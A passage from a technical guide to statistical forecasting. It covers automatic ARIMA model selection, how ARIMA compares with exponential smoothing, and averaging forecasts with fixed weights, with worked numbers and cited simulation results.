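At 96 observations, the Python error is more than twice the R error, although both programs chose among the same forms by the same score. The Python optimiser estimated a seasonal weight $\gamma$ near zero, which kept the seasonal pattern almost fixed, while R estimated a high one. The R fit of the same form also had a much higher likelihood, so the Python optimiser had missed a better fit. On the simulated ETS(A,A,A) series, the two programs' errors differed by only 6% at that length.

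A seasonal weight near zero can be correct, as the Australian holiday trips show, but it is suspicious when the seasonal pattern has visibly changed over the years. The user can then refit the same form in another program, such as R or statsmodels' *ETS models* in Python. For an additive-error form, the simplest check is to compare the sums of squared one-step errors, because programs may drop different constants from the likelihood they report. If one program's sum is clearly larger, its search stopped early, and the user can keep the other fit or restart the search from a higher $\gamma$.

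Agreement between programs is weaker evidence. At 48 observations both gave almost the same results, and both had errors about 70% above those of the seasonal naive forecast, even though they had chosen seasonal forms for nearly every series. Comparing programs finds only faults in the search, so to find a poor model that both fit correctly, the user has to hold out the last year and check whether ETS beats the seasonal naive forecast on it.

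## ARIMA with automatic model selection

An ARIMA model (autoregressive integrated moving average) describes how each value in a series depends on earlier values and earlier forecast errors. It can capture a huge range of patterns, but its terms rarely correspond to a visible trend or season, as George (2025) points out in the course notes *ARIMA*. In an ETS model, by contrast, a user can see the level, slope and seasonal effects in a plot. Many forecasters have avoided ARIMA models because choosing the terms seemed subjective and difficult. Hyndman and Khandakar's 2008 algorithm, `auto.arima` in R, chooses them by fixed rules, and StatsForecast's AutoARIMA in Python follows the same procedure.

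### Differences, past values and past errors

The autoregressive and moving-average terms require a stationary series, one whose distribution does not change over time. According to the University of New Mexico's *ARIMA models*, such a series looks roughly horizontal, has constant variance and shows no patterns that are predictable in the long term. Most business and economic series wander or grow, so the program first differences them, replacing the values with the changes between consecutive values. For example, the series 100, 104, 102, 108 becomes 4, −2, 6, and differencing again gives −6, 8. The letter $d$ stands for the number of times the program differences the series. After forecasting the changes, the program adds them up to return to the original scale, which is why the model is called "integrated".

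An autoregressive term makes each value depend on an earlier one. With a single term and a mean of $\mu$,

$$y_t=\mu+\phi\,(y_{t-1}-\mu)+\varepsilon_t ,\qquad \hat y_{T+h}=\mu+\phi^h\,(y_T-\mu).$$

If the mean is 100, $\phi=0.7$ and the last value is 108, the forecasts are 105.6, 103.9 and so on, reaching 100.1 by the twelfth step. No ETS model can produce forecasts that return to a fixed mean like this, because all ETS models are non-stationary.

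A moving-average term makes each value depend on an earlier forecast error. It is unrelated to the rolling average of the same name. With a single term, $y_t=\mu+\varepsilon_t+\theta\varepsilon_{t-1}$. If $\theta=0.4$ and the last value was 5 above its forecast, the next forecast is 2 above the mean. All later forecasts equal the mean, since the expected value of future errors is zero.

ARIMA($p,d,q$) combines $p$ autoregressive terms, $d$ differences and $q$ moving-average terms. If $y'_t$ is the series after differencing, the model is

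$$y'_t=c+\phi_1y'_{t-1}+\dots+\phi_py'_{t-p}+\varepsilon_t+\theta_1\varepsilon_{t-1}+\dots+\theta_q\varepsilon_{t-q}.$$

The seasonal extension, ARIMA($p,d,q$)($P,D,Q$)$_m$, adds the same ingredients at a distance of one or more whole cycles. A seasonal difference subtracts the value one cycle earlier, so each January becomes its change from the previous January. A common form for monthly data is ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)$_{12}$. With $w_t=(y_t-y_{t-1})-(y_{t-12}-y_{t-13})$, which compares this month's change with the change in the same month last year, the model is

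$$w_t=\varepsilon_t+\theta\varepsilon_{t-1}+\Theta\varepsilon_{t-12}+\theta\Theta\varepsilon_{t-13}.$$

This ARIMA model has two coefficients and an error variance, whereas ETS(A,A,A) has 17 parameters on monthly data. Differencing removes the level, slope and seasonal pattern, so the program does not have to estimate starting values for them. It also loses the first 13 observations, which lack the earlier values needed for the subtraction.

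### The random walk and smoothing as ARIMA models

ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant is the random walk, $y_t=y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$. With a constant, it is the random walk with drift.

ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant gives the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing. Its one-step forecast is the last value plus $\theta$ times the last error, and the error is the last value minus its own forecast:

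$$\hat y_{t+1}=y_t+\theta\,(y_t-\hat y_t).$$

Substituting $\theta=\alpha-1$ gives

$$\hat y_{t+1}=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)\hat y_t ,$$

which is the smoothing equation, with the forecast in the place of the level. Further ahead the forecast stays flat, since the model expects no further errors. With $\alpha=0.3$, and so $\theta=-0.7$, the forecast for the last invented value is 101.44 and the error is 6.56. The next forecast is 108 − 0.7 × 6.56 = 103.4, the same number that smoothing gave.

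The sign of $\theta$ differs between programs, which matters when comparing their output. The lecture notes *ARIMA Models* use $\theta=\alpha-1$, as R does, but SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* gives $\theta=1-\alpha$ because SAS subtracts the moving-average term.

OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS*, a textbook section, lists the other equivalences. The last column gives the smoothing parameters that correspond to the coefficients of a fitted ARIMA model. Here $\beta$ is $\alpha\beta^*$ in the notation of Holt's method:

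| ETS model | Equivalent ARIMA model | Smoothing parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,N), simple smoothing | ARIMA(0,1,1) | $\alpha=1+\theta_1$ |
| ETS(A,A,N), Holt's trend | ARIMA(0,2,2) | $\alpha=1-\theta_2$, $\beta=1+\theta_1+\theta_2$ |
| ETS(A,Ad,N), damped trend | ARIMA(1,1,2) | $\phi=\phi_1$, $\alpha=1-\theta_2/\phi_1$, $\beta=1+\theta_1/\phi_1+\theta_2/\phi_1^2$ |
| ETS(A,A,A), additive Holt–Winters | ARIMA(0,1,$m+1$)(0,1,0)$_m$ | the ARIMA coefficients must satisfy many restrictions |

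These equivalences cover only the additive models. ETS models with multiplicative errors or seasonality have no ARIMA counterpart, so users usually take logarithms before fitting ARIMA to a series whose seasonal swings grow with its level. Hyndman and Khandakar did so for the monthly number of visitors to Australia.

Even when an ARIMA model has the same form as exponential smoothing, its fitted parameter can fall outside the range that smoothing normally allows. For monthly yields on ten-year US bonds, the selection algorithm chose ARIMA(0,1,1) with $\theta=0.32$, which corresponds to a smoothing weight of 1.32. If the forecast was 4.0% and the yield came in at 4.5%, the next forecast is 4.66%, which is above both. A smoothing weight between 0 and 1 always gives a forecast between the old forecast and the new observation.

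### Choosing the number of differences

The algorithm chooses the number of differences first, using statistical tests instead of AICc, a score that rewards fit and penalises parameters. AICc is calculated from the likelihood of the differenced data, so models with different numbers of differences are scored on different data. For the series 100, 104, 102, 108, a model without differencing is scored on those four values, while a model with one difference is scored on the changes 4, −2 and 6. These scores are not comparable. The original values have no likelihood under a differenced model, because the model does not specify where the series started.

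R's basic `arima` function makes the scores for different values of $d$ formally comparable by assuming that the unseen starting values have a mean of zero and a very large variance. Hyndman and Khandakar found that choosing $d$ by the lowest score then tends to give too many differences, which harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals. For example, if a series is a fixed level plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, forecasting one step ahead with its mean gives an error variance of about $\sigma^2$. A random walk forecast, which applies one needless difference, gives $2\sigma^2$. ARIMA(0,2,0), which applies two and extends the last change in a straight line, gives $6\sigma^2$.

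They therefore prefer a test that starts from the assumption that the series is stationary and differences it only on evidence to the contrary. In the better-known Dickey–Fuller test, the starting assumption is that the series needs a difference, so weak evidence leads to differencing. The KPSS test, which the algorithm uses, adds up the deviations from the mean:

$$\text{KPSS}=\frac{1}{T^2 s^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t^2,\qquad S_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(y_i-\bar y),$$

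where $s^2$ estimates the long-run variance. In a stationary series the deviations soon cancel and $S_t$ stays small. A wandering series remains on one side of its mean for long stretches, so $S_t$ grows large. If the statistic exceeds 0.463, the 5% threshold, the program differences the series and tests again. It stops at the first result below the threshold, or after two differences.

Hyndman and Khandakar acknowledge that the econometrician David Hendry took the opposite view. Differencing has an advantage after a sudden jump in level, because a random walk forecasts from the new level at once, while a stationary model pulls the forecast back towards an average that includes the old one.

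For seasonal data, the program first decides whether to take a seasonal difference and then applies the KPSS test to the result. In 2008 it used the Canova–Hansen test for this decision, which tests whether the seasonal pattern changes over time. If the pattern was stable, the program took no seasonal difference and modelled the seasonality with only the seasonal autoregressive and moving-average terms. The seasonal effects forecast by these terms fade over time. With $\Phi=0.5$, next year's effect is half of this year's, and the following year's is a quarter.

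Version 8.3 of the R package replaced the test with a measure of seasonal strength, according to the change log on CRAN, the archive that distributes R packages. The program splits the series into trend, season and remainder, and calculates

$$F=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{remainder})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{season}+\text{remainder})}\right).$$

The procedure takes one seasonal difference if the seasonal strength $F$ exceeds 0.64. For example, a yearly sine wave with amplitude 10 has a variance of 50, so with noise of standard deviation 2 the strength is 1 − 4/54 = 0.93. A strong seasonal pattern therefore leads to a seasonal difference even if the pattern never changes, and the forecast repeats it at full size.

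### The stepwise search

With the differences fixed, all remaining candidates describe the same data, and AICc can rank them. (The 2008 version used plain AIC, and a later release switched to AICc.) The parameter count is $p+q+P+Q$, plus one for the error variance and one for a constant if the model has one. The search starts from four models:

| Starting model, non-seasonal data | Starting model, seasonal data |
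|---|---|
| ARIMA(2,$d$,2) | ARIMA(2,$d$,2)(1,$D$,1) |
| ARIMA(0,$d$,0) | ARIMA(0,$d$,0)(0,$D$,0) |
| ARIMA(1,$d$,0) | ARIMA(1,$d$,0)(1,$D$,0) |
| ARIMA(0,$d$,1) | ARIMA(0,$d$,1)(0,$D$,1) |

The textbook section *ARIMA modelling in R* lists a fifth starting model, ARIMA(0,$d$,0) without a constant, which is used when $d$ is at most 1. For a non-seasonal series with one difference, this model is the random walk, so the program always considers it.

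The model with the lowest score becomes the current model, and the program tries up to 17 neighbours. It changes one of $p$, $q$, $P$ and $Q$ by one, changes both $p$ and $q$ by one, changes both $P$ and $Q$ by one, or adds or removes the constant. As soon as a neighbour has a lower score, it becomes the current model and the program tries its neighbours. The search ends when no neighbour has a lower score.

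On short series, the penalty strongly favors simple models. For example, a series of 24 observations has 23 changes after one difference. ARIMA(2,1,2) with a constant then has six parameters and a total penalty of 17.25, while the random walk has one parameter and a penalty of 2.19. The larger model is chosen over the random walk only if it cuts the error variance by about 48% or more.

By default, $p$ and $q$ cannot exceed 5 during the search, and $P$ and $Q$ cannot exceed 2. Since version 3.17, no term can use a lag longer than a third of the series. With 24 monthly observations the limit is 8 months, which rules out seasonal terms because they need a lag of at least 12. Since version 8.16, the program also takes no seasonal difference when it has only two cycles of data. It therefore cannot model seasonality in such short series, a problem it shares with automatic ETS.

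The program rejects any model that is close to instability or whose numerical fitting fails, since a model that is hard to fit is probably a bad one for the data. To check stability, it finds the roots of the polynomials formed by the coefficients and rejects the model if any root is smaller than 1.001 in absolute value. For a single autoregressive term the root is $1/\phi$, so the program rejects $\phi$ above 0.999, where the term would act as another difference. For a single moving-average term it rejects $\theta$ below −0.999. Differencing pure noise gives $\theta=-1$, since the change in noise is $\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{t-1}$. The starting model with no terms has no roots to check, so the algorithm always returns a model.

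### When the model may have a constant

Without differencing, the constant $c$ gives the series a non-zero mean. With one difference, it gives the forecast a straight-line trend. With two, it would give a curve, adding $c\,h(h+1)/2$ to the forecast $h$ steps ahead, so a constant of 0.5 would add 39 after 12 steps and 150 after 24. The program therefore allows a constant only if $d+D$ is at most 1. Hyndman, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe this as deliberate in the R package manual *Forecasting Functions for Time Series and Linear Models*, and their function for fitting a single ARIMA model leaves out the constant even if the user asks for one.

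An ARIMA model with two differences and no constant still forecasts a trend. ARIMA(0,2,0) adds the last observed change at every future step, so it forecasts 114 and 120 for the invented series. The actual values were 110 and 107.

### Stepwise or full search

The user can switch off the stepwise search and have the program fit every model within the limits. At the default settings, a full search of a seasonal series covers 96 combinations of orders, each with and without a constant where the program allows one, for a total of up to 192 models. The stepwise search fits at most 94 models and usually far fewer, but it is still slow compared with other methods. On seasonal series of 96 observations, Ebrahim and El-Kotory timed stepwise AutoARIMA at 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, against 0.11 seconds for AutoETS and 0.003 for seasonal naive. At those speeds, 100,000 such series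 would take 66 hours with ARIMA and 3 hours with ETS.

The stepwise search can stop at a model that scores better than all its neighbours even though a better one lies further away. Suppose each change in a series depends only on the change three periods earlier. Starting from ARIMA(0,1,0), the program tries adding one autoregressive term, one moving-average term, or both. None of these improves the fit enough to offset the penalty for extra terms, so the search ends. The correct form, ARIMA(3,1,0), is three steps away, and the program can find it only if the larger starting model, ARIMA(2,1,2), scores best in the first round.

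Hyndman and colleagues chose the default settings for speed on many series. For a single important series, they recommend using the full search and turning off the approximation that the program uses to compare models when a series has more than 150 observations or a seasonal period above 12. According to their manual, the full search considers only models with $p+q+P+Q$ of at most 5. This limit does not apply to the stepwise search, whose seasonal starting model, ARIMA(2,$d$,2)(1,$D$,1), already has a total of 6. A user who switches to the full search should also raise the limit, or the search may return a model with a worse score than the stepwise search did.

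### Comparing ARIMA with ETS

AICc can't be used to choose between ARIMA and ETS models, because the programs that fit them calculate the likelihood differently. OTexts fits both to 20 years of quarterly Australian cement production and gets an AICc of −107.3 for ARIMA and −0.6 for ETS. The gap comes from the different scales of the two scores, as both models have seven parameters and nearly identical typical one-step errors on the fitted data, at 0.100 for ARIMA and 0.102 for ETS. On a common scale, a gap of 107 would be overwhelming evidence for ARIMA. On the next six years of data, ETS was more accurate, with a MASE of 1.05 compared with 1.15 for ARIMA.

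Comparing ARIMA with ETS requires forecasts of data that neither model was fitted to. For a long series, the user can hold out the last few years, as in the cement example. For a shorter one, OTexts uses time-series cross-validation, which fits both models to the first part of the series, forecasts the next value, adds the observed value to the data, refits the models and repeats to the end of the series. On annual Australian air passenger numbers, this gave a mean squared error of 7.9 for ETS and 9.6 for ARIMA. Neither example shows that ETS is better in general.

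### What automatic selection costs

The error added by automatic model selection is easiest to see on data whose true model is known. Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared AutoARIMA with a version that was given the correct orders and only had to estimate the coefficients. On three non-seasonal processes with 24 observations, AutoARIMA's errors were 9.9% to 13.9% larger. For a series with one autoregressive term, whose coefficient was 0.7, the MASE was 1.485 for AutoARIMA and 1.351 for the version given the correct orders. With so few observations, patterns in the noise often look like real terms or hide them.

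Their results for AutoARIMA and the matching naive rule show how the balance changes with length. All three processes in this table are ARIMA processes, so a correct model was always within the family that the program searches:

| Observations | One autoregressive term: random walk | AutoARIMA | Wandering with drift: random walk | AutoARIMA | Seasonal, monthly: seasonal naive | AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
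| 24 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 4.41 | 5.28 | 1.03 | 2.28 |
| 48 | 1.63 | 1.42 | 4.25 | 4.68 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 96 | 1.63 | 1.32 | 4.13 | 3.94 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 1.62 | 1.27 | 4.51 | 4.20 | 1.05 | 0.89 |

On the drifting series, AutoARIMA was 20% worse than the random walk with 24 observations and overtook it somewhere between 48 and 96. Selecting the orders raised the error by at most 13.9%, so a version given the orders must have had a MASE of at least 4.63, which is still worse than the random walk. Estimating the coefficients and the drift from 23 changes therefore led to larger errors than ignoring them.

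On the seasonal series with four or more cycles, AutoARIMA was the most accurate method, ahead of the other classical methods and Google's TimesFM-3 network. Its lead over seasonal naive was under 1% at 48 observations, 12% at 96 and 16% at 200. With 48 observations, it chose a seasonal form for all 200 series but the true orders for only 52. Many ARIMA models with different orders give nearly the same forecasts, so AutoARIMA can forecast well without finding the true model, and the exact orders it chooses are not very informative.

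Even on data from an ETS(A,A,A) process, AutoARIMA's errors were 3% to 8% lower than AutoETS's at 48, 96 and 200 observations. At 48 observations it most often chose ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)$_{12}$, which has three parameters, while the true ETS model has 17. The R versions of the two methods were closer in accuracy, and ETS was more accurate at 96 observations.

Selection also makes the prediction intervals too narrow, because the usual formulas ignore uncertainty about the chosen model and its coefficients. On the five ARIMA and ETS processes with constant noise, AutoARIMA's 80% intervals contained 71% to 78% of outcomes, averaged over the four lengths.

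### Checking a fitted model

The residuals, the model's one-step errors on the past data, should look like noise. If they are correlated with each other, the model has missed something predictable. The Ljung–Box test combines the first $K$ correlations $r_k$ into one number,

$$Q=T(T+2)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_k^2}{T-k},$$

and a small p-value means that the correlations are too large to be chance. The usual causes are a wrong seasonal period or a search that stopped early, so the remedies are to correct the period or run the full search with higher limits. A model can pass and still forecast worse than its rival. Both cement models passed comfortably, with p-values of 0.9 for ARIMA and 0.6 for ETS.

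The selected model order is also worth checking. ARIMA(0,0,0) means pure noise around a mean, which is unsuitable for a series that plainly wanders. In 2012, a bug in version 3.23 of the R package returned this model about half the time, until the next version fixed it. A second program is a useful check, especially on short series. In Ebrahim and El-Kotory's tests on seasonal data, the R and Python versions of auto ARIMA agreed within about 2% at 48 observations or more. But at 24 observations of the seasonal ARIMA process, the MASE was 2.87 in R and 2.28 in Python.

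Checking a model's trend and intervals requires a plot over the full forecast horizon. The main warning sign is a model with two differences, because its forecast extends the recent slope and its uncertainty grows very fast. For ARIMA(0,2,0), the error variance 12 steps ahead is 650 times the one-step variance, compared with 12 times for a random walk, so the interval is about 25 times as wide as at one step. If the series could not plausibly reach the interval's limits, the user can set $d=1$ by hand and compare the two models on held-out data.

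A single past event can also make intervals too wide. Ebrahim and El-Kotory simulated series with a jump in level ten times the size of the noise. AutoARIMA's 80% intervals for these series contained 98.6% of outcomes, because the jump inflated the estimate of the error variance. Refitting the model to the data after the jump fixes this, if enough data remain.

An interval that is too narrow is harder to spot. Hyndman and Khandakar fitted both methods to US electricity generation from 1949 to 2003, in billions of kilowatt-hours. The algorithm chose ARIMA(2,1,2) with a drift of 66 a year, and its residuals had almost no correlation from one year to the next. The forecasts for 2013 were:

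| Method | Forecast for 2013 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Auto ARIMA | 4,529 | 4,172 to 4,887 |
| ETS(M,A,N) | 4,371 | 3,012 to 5,730 |

Actual generation in 2013 was about 4,070, below the whole ARIMA interval. With one difference and a constant, the model assumes that average growth never changes, so its interval does not allow for a lasting slowdown. The ETS model lets the slope change from year to year, which makes its interval nearly four times as wide. When the chosen ARIMA model has a drift and the horizon is long, the user should compare its interval with the one from ETS and, if they differ this much, decide whether the past growth rate is certain to last.

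## Averaging several models with fixed weights

A forecaster with no good reason to prefer auto ARIMA or ETS can average their forecasts. For American electricity generation in 2013, auto ARIMA was 459 billion kilowatt-hours too high and ETS was 301 too high, so their average was 380 too high. In this case, averaging only protected against picking the worse model. It helps more when one forecast is too high and the other too low, because their errors partly cancel. Makridakis and colleagues report that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations.

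### Why averaging helps

If $e_1,\dots,e_N$ are the errors of $N$ forecasts of the same value, the error of their average is the average of the $e_i$. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, so

$$\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i\right|\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|e_i| .$$

The two sides are equal only if no errors cancel, as with the electricity forecasts. In the invented series 100, 104, 102, 108, some do. The drift forecast was too high and simple smoothing too low:

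| Forecast | First step (actual 110) | Second step (actual 107) | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | 110.7 | 113.3 | 0.875 |
| Simple smoothing, $\alpha=0.3$ | 103.4 | 103.4 | 1.27 |
| Average of the two | 107.0 | 108.4 | 0.54 |

The average beats both members but not the plain random walk, which had a MASE of 0.375. The inequality only guarantees that an average is no worse than its typical member, so it can still be worse than the best one.

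For squared errors, the size of the gain is exact:

$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2}-\left(\frac{e_1-e_2}{2}\right)^2 .$$

The actual value cancels out of $e_1-e_2$, so the last term depends only on how far apart the two forecasts are. The further apart they are, the more the average improves on its typical member.

Under MASE, the error of an averaged forecast is never larger than the average error of the individual forecasts. This does not hold for sMAPE, because the forecast also appears in its denominator. If the actual value is 10 and two models forecast 10 and 30, their symmetric errors are 0% and 100%, with a mean of 50%, but the average forecast, 20, has an error of 67%.

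Over many forecasts, the gain from averaging depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the models' errors. If two unbiased forecasts have the same error variance $\sigma^2$, their average has error variance $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. The typical error therefore shrinks by 13% when $\rho = 0.5$, but by less than 3% when $\rho = 0.9$.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory averaged Theta, ETS and auto ARIMA on 1,000 monthly M4 series, using the last 24, 48 or 96 observations or the full history. At every length, the average's MASE was 1% to 4% lower than that of the best single model. The best single model was ETS with 24 or 48 observations and auto ARIMA with 96 or the full history, so averaging removed the need to choose between them.

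### The forecast combination puzzle

If one model is more accurate than the other, it seems sensible to give it more weight. Bates and Granger worked out the best weights in 1969. For two unbiased forecasts with error standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the weight on the first that gives the smallest error variance is

$$w=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

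Suppose the errors of two forecasts have standard deviations 1 and 1.1 and correlation 0.8. The best weight on the first forecast is 0.33/0.45 = 0.73, which gives the combination an error variance of 0.968. Equal weights give 0.9925. Knowing the best weight exactly therefore reduces the variance by 0.0245, or about 2.5%.

The forecaster has to estimate the weight from past errors. Here, a weight that is wrong by $\delta$ adds $0.45\,\delta^2$ to the variance, so an error of 0.25 adds 0.028, which is more than the whole gain. Errors of that size are common because, with 24 past forecast errors, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.30. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that the estimate is often further from the best weight than equal weights are.

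Stock and Watson named the puzzle in 2004, after repeatedly finding that simple averages beat sophisticated weighting. In *Combining Forecasts*, Elliott and Liao (2025) compare the gain from weighting with the error added by estimating the weights. With $m$ forecasts and $T$ past errors for each, estimating the weights by least squares raises the expected squared error by a fraction $(m-1)/T$, even under ideal conditions. In the example above, the gain exceeds this increase only after about 40 past errors, but some yearly M4 series have just 13 observations.

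They then looked at how much the best weights usually gain over equal weights. They drew random sets of correlations for equally accurate forecasts with positively correlated errors, as they had found among professional forecasters of American GDP. The best weights improved on equal weights by less than 5% in the vast majority of draws. Estimating the weights for seven forecasts from 100 past errors adds 6% to the error, which is more than nearly all of these gains. They also tested real GDP forecasts, using 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all forecast the same 40 or more quarters. Equal weights were more accurate in about half of the groups on data not used to estimate the weights.

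Equal weights can beat fitted weights by much more than this. A common model of stock market volatility combines yesterday's value, last week's average and last month's average, using weights fitted by least squares. *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model* replaced the fitted weights with equal ones for the Dow Jones index and found large improvements at every horizon.

Researchers disagree about how much of the puzzle comes from estimating the weights. *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016) shows that estimated weights can bias a combination of unbiased forecasts and raise its variance. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) attributes the puzzle mainly to errors in fitting the member models, which make measured accuracy vary so much that standard tests cannot tell one set of weights from another. On either account, a forecaster with a short series can use fixed weights,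 because estimating them would either reduce accuracy or bring no detectable gain.

A common compromise is to ignore the correlation and weight each forecast by the inverse of its error variance, which Smith and Wallis (2009) support in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. This requires only the two variances. In the example, it gives a weight of 0.55 and a variance of 0.984, which achieves over a third of the possible gain. Fiorucci and Louzada (2020), in *GROEC*, weighted Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA by their past accuracy on each series and came fifth in M4. M4-Meta avoids the shortage of past errors by learning its weights from many other series.

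### Three fixed recipes

The M4 organisers included a benchmark called Comb, the plain mean of simple smoothing, Holt's trend and the damped trend. It applies the three methods after the same seasonal test and adjustment as Naive2. If all three methods had the same level, with a slope of 2 and damping of 0.9, their forecasts 12 steps ahead would be 0, 24 and 12.9 above the level. Comb would be 12.3 above it, almost the same as the damped trend. At 24 steps, Comb would be 21.5 above the level and the damped trend only 16.6, because Comb always gives a third of its weight to Holt's straight line.

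The second method is the equal average of auto ARIMA and ETS. These two models differ from each other more than the members of Comb do, since an ARIMA model can return to a fixed mean and ETS can have multiplicative seasonality. Free Range Statistics' blog post *Forecast Combination* (2016), which implements the method as a single R function, reports that the average beat both models and nearly every entrant on the M3 series.

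The third is SCUM, the Simple Combination of Univariate Models, which Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020), in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, entered in M4, where it came sixth. It has four members:

- ETS, with the form chosen by AICc;
- complex exponential smoothing, which moves gradually between a flat forecast and a trend, so the program does not have to choose one or the other;
- auto ARIMA;
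- the dynamic optimised Theta model, which estimates the curvature parameter instead of fixing it at 2.

For each step ahead, the program takes the median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two, and replaces any negative result with zero. It does the same with the upper and lower interval limits. On simulated monthly series of 5 to 20 years, SCUM took 1.9 to 4.5 seconds per series on a laptop, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for ETS alone.

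### Mean or median

A median protects against a single wild forecast. If four models forecast 100, 102, 104 and 140, the mean is 111.5 and the median 103. Petropoulos and Svetunkov compared their median with the mean of the same four models on all 100,000 M4 series. Positive numbers mean that the mean had larger errors:

| Frequency | sMAPE of the mean relative to the median | MASE of the mean relative to the median |
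|---|---|---|
| Yearly | +0.9% | −0.1% |
| Quarterly | +0.7% | +0.2% |
| Monthly | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Weekly | +1.5% | +1.2% |
| Daily | +0.8% | +1.8% |
| Hourly | +16.0% | +5.7% |
| All series | +0.3% | 0.0% |

The choice between the mean and the median made a large difference on the hourly series and hardly any at the other frequencies. On the hourly series, complex exponential smoothing had an sMAPE more than twice that of the combination, and its poor forecasts affected the mean much more than the median.

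In Ebrahim and El-Kotory's 2026 simulations, the median of Theta, ETS and auto ARIMA did slightly worse than their mean, with an average MASE of 1.712 compared with 1.656. The mean's absolute error is never larger than the average absolute error of the three models, but the median's can be, because when two of the models make the same error, the median makes it too. For example, if the three forecasts are too high by 0, 4 and 4, their average error is 2.7 and so is the error of the mean, but the median is too high by 4.

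Earlier studies also disagree on whether the mean or the median is better. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites studies that favour the mean, others that favour the median and others that find no significant difference. It also describes trimmed means, which drop the most extreme forecasts before averaging and look attractive when the models disagree widely. For four or more models running unattended on thousands of series, the median is safer because nobody will notice the occasional wild forecast.

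### Which models, and how many

Adding a less accurate model can improve an average, but the weaker the model is, the more its errors must differ from those of the others. Suppose the better of two models has an error standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. An equal-weight average is then more accurate than the better model alone as long as the second model's error standard deviation is below 1.30. The limit falls to 1.11 with a correlation of 0.8 and to 1.03 with 0.95.

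Wang and colleagues review rules for choosing which models to average. Lichtendahl and Winkler remove every model that does worse than Naive2, then remove one model from any pair whose errors are highly correlated. Another rule ranks the models by accuracy and cuts the list where performance drops sharply. On four datasets, this ranking rule beat both picking a single model and averaging all of them.

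Each extra model helps less than the one before. With $N$ equally accurate forecasts and the same correlation between every pair, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2[\rho+(1-\rho)/N]$:

| Number of models | Variance, correlation 0.5 | Variance, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.850 |
| 8 | 0.563 | 0.825 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.800 |

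Four models already give three quarters of the reduction available from any number, which is a good reason to stop at three to five.

Near-copies make an average less accurate because they take weight away from the other members. Elliott and Liao simulated eight equally accurate forecasts, of which six were strongly correlated with one another and two were independent of each other. The plain average of all eight had a squared error of 1.55. Averaging only the subset with the best record over 100 past errors reduced it to 1.41. When seven of the eight were independent, choosing a subset this way raised the error from 1.12 to 1.17. Using judgement to drop near-copies, such as a second version of exponential smoothing, avoids the error that the search can add.

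### Combining prediction intervals

Automatic intervals are usually too narrow, so a combined interval has to correct for that as well as for disagreement between the models. The electricity forecasts show how much the rule matters. The last row assumes that both models' forecast distributions are normal:

| 95% interval for 2013 | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Auto ARIMA | 4,172 | 4,887 |
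| ETS | 3,012 | 5,730 |
| Widest range | 3,012 | 5,730 |
| Average of the limits | 3,592 | 5,309 |
| Equal mixture of the two distributions | 3,230 | 5,512 |

Averaging the limits of the models' prediction intervals ignores disagreement about the centre. If two models forecast 100 and 110, each with a standard deviation of 5, the averaged interval is centred on 105 and is no wider than either original. A mixture treats each model as equally likely to be right, which raises the standard deviation to 7.1. Wang and colleagues report that averaging the limits, and quantiles generally, has done better overall in theory and in tests, because mixtures tend to be too wide if the models' intervals are accurate. Mixtures can help when the models are overconfident, as automatic models often are.

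Free Range Statistics tested the widest range on all 3,003 M3 series. The table gives the share of outcomes inside each interval:

| Method | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ETS | 75% | 90% |
| Auto ARIMA | 74% | 88% |
| Widest range of the two | 83% | 94% |

The range was slightly too wide at 80% and almost exactly right at 95%. Slides from the same site, Free Range Statistics, titled *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, quote the objection that such intervals are far too conservative. The objection is stronger when more models are combined, because adding a model can widen the range but never narrow it. The rule therefore suits two models, but averaging the limits is a better starting point for three or more. On Ebrahim and El-Kotory's 1,000 M4 series, averaging the limits of the 80% intervals from Theta, ETS and auto ARIMA produced intervals that contained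 78.9% of outcomes, compared with 72.3% to 78.4% for the individual models.

### When a member fails

In a plain mean of $N$ models, an error in one model's forecast shifts the average by $1/N$ of that error, so a forecast that is 40 too high raises a four-model average by 10. Neither the mean nor the median helps much if several models fail for the same reason.

The average did poorly on Ebrahim and El-Kotory's series with a drifting seasonal pattern. With 96 monthly observations, Theta and the Python ETS program both forecast an outdated seasonal pattern, so the average had 2.08 times the error of auto ARIMA, the member that worked. With 24 observations, ETS and auto ARIMA almost never included a seasonal component, and the average had three times the error of the seasonal naive forecast. Replacing Theta with its dynamic optimised version made almost no difference, because that version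 also uses fixed seasonal indices.

Auto ARIMA alone had a lower mean error than the three-model average across all the simulated processes, contrary to the prediction made before the experiment. On the real M4 series, the average had the lower mean error. Theta or ETS had very large errors on several of the simulated processes, and an equally weighted average includes a third of each such error.

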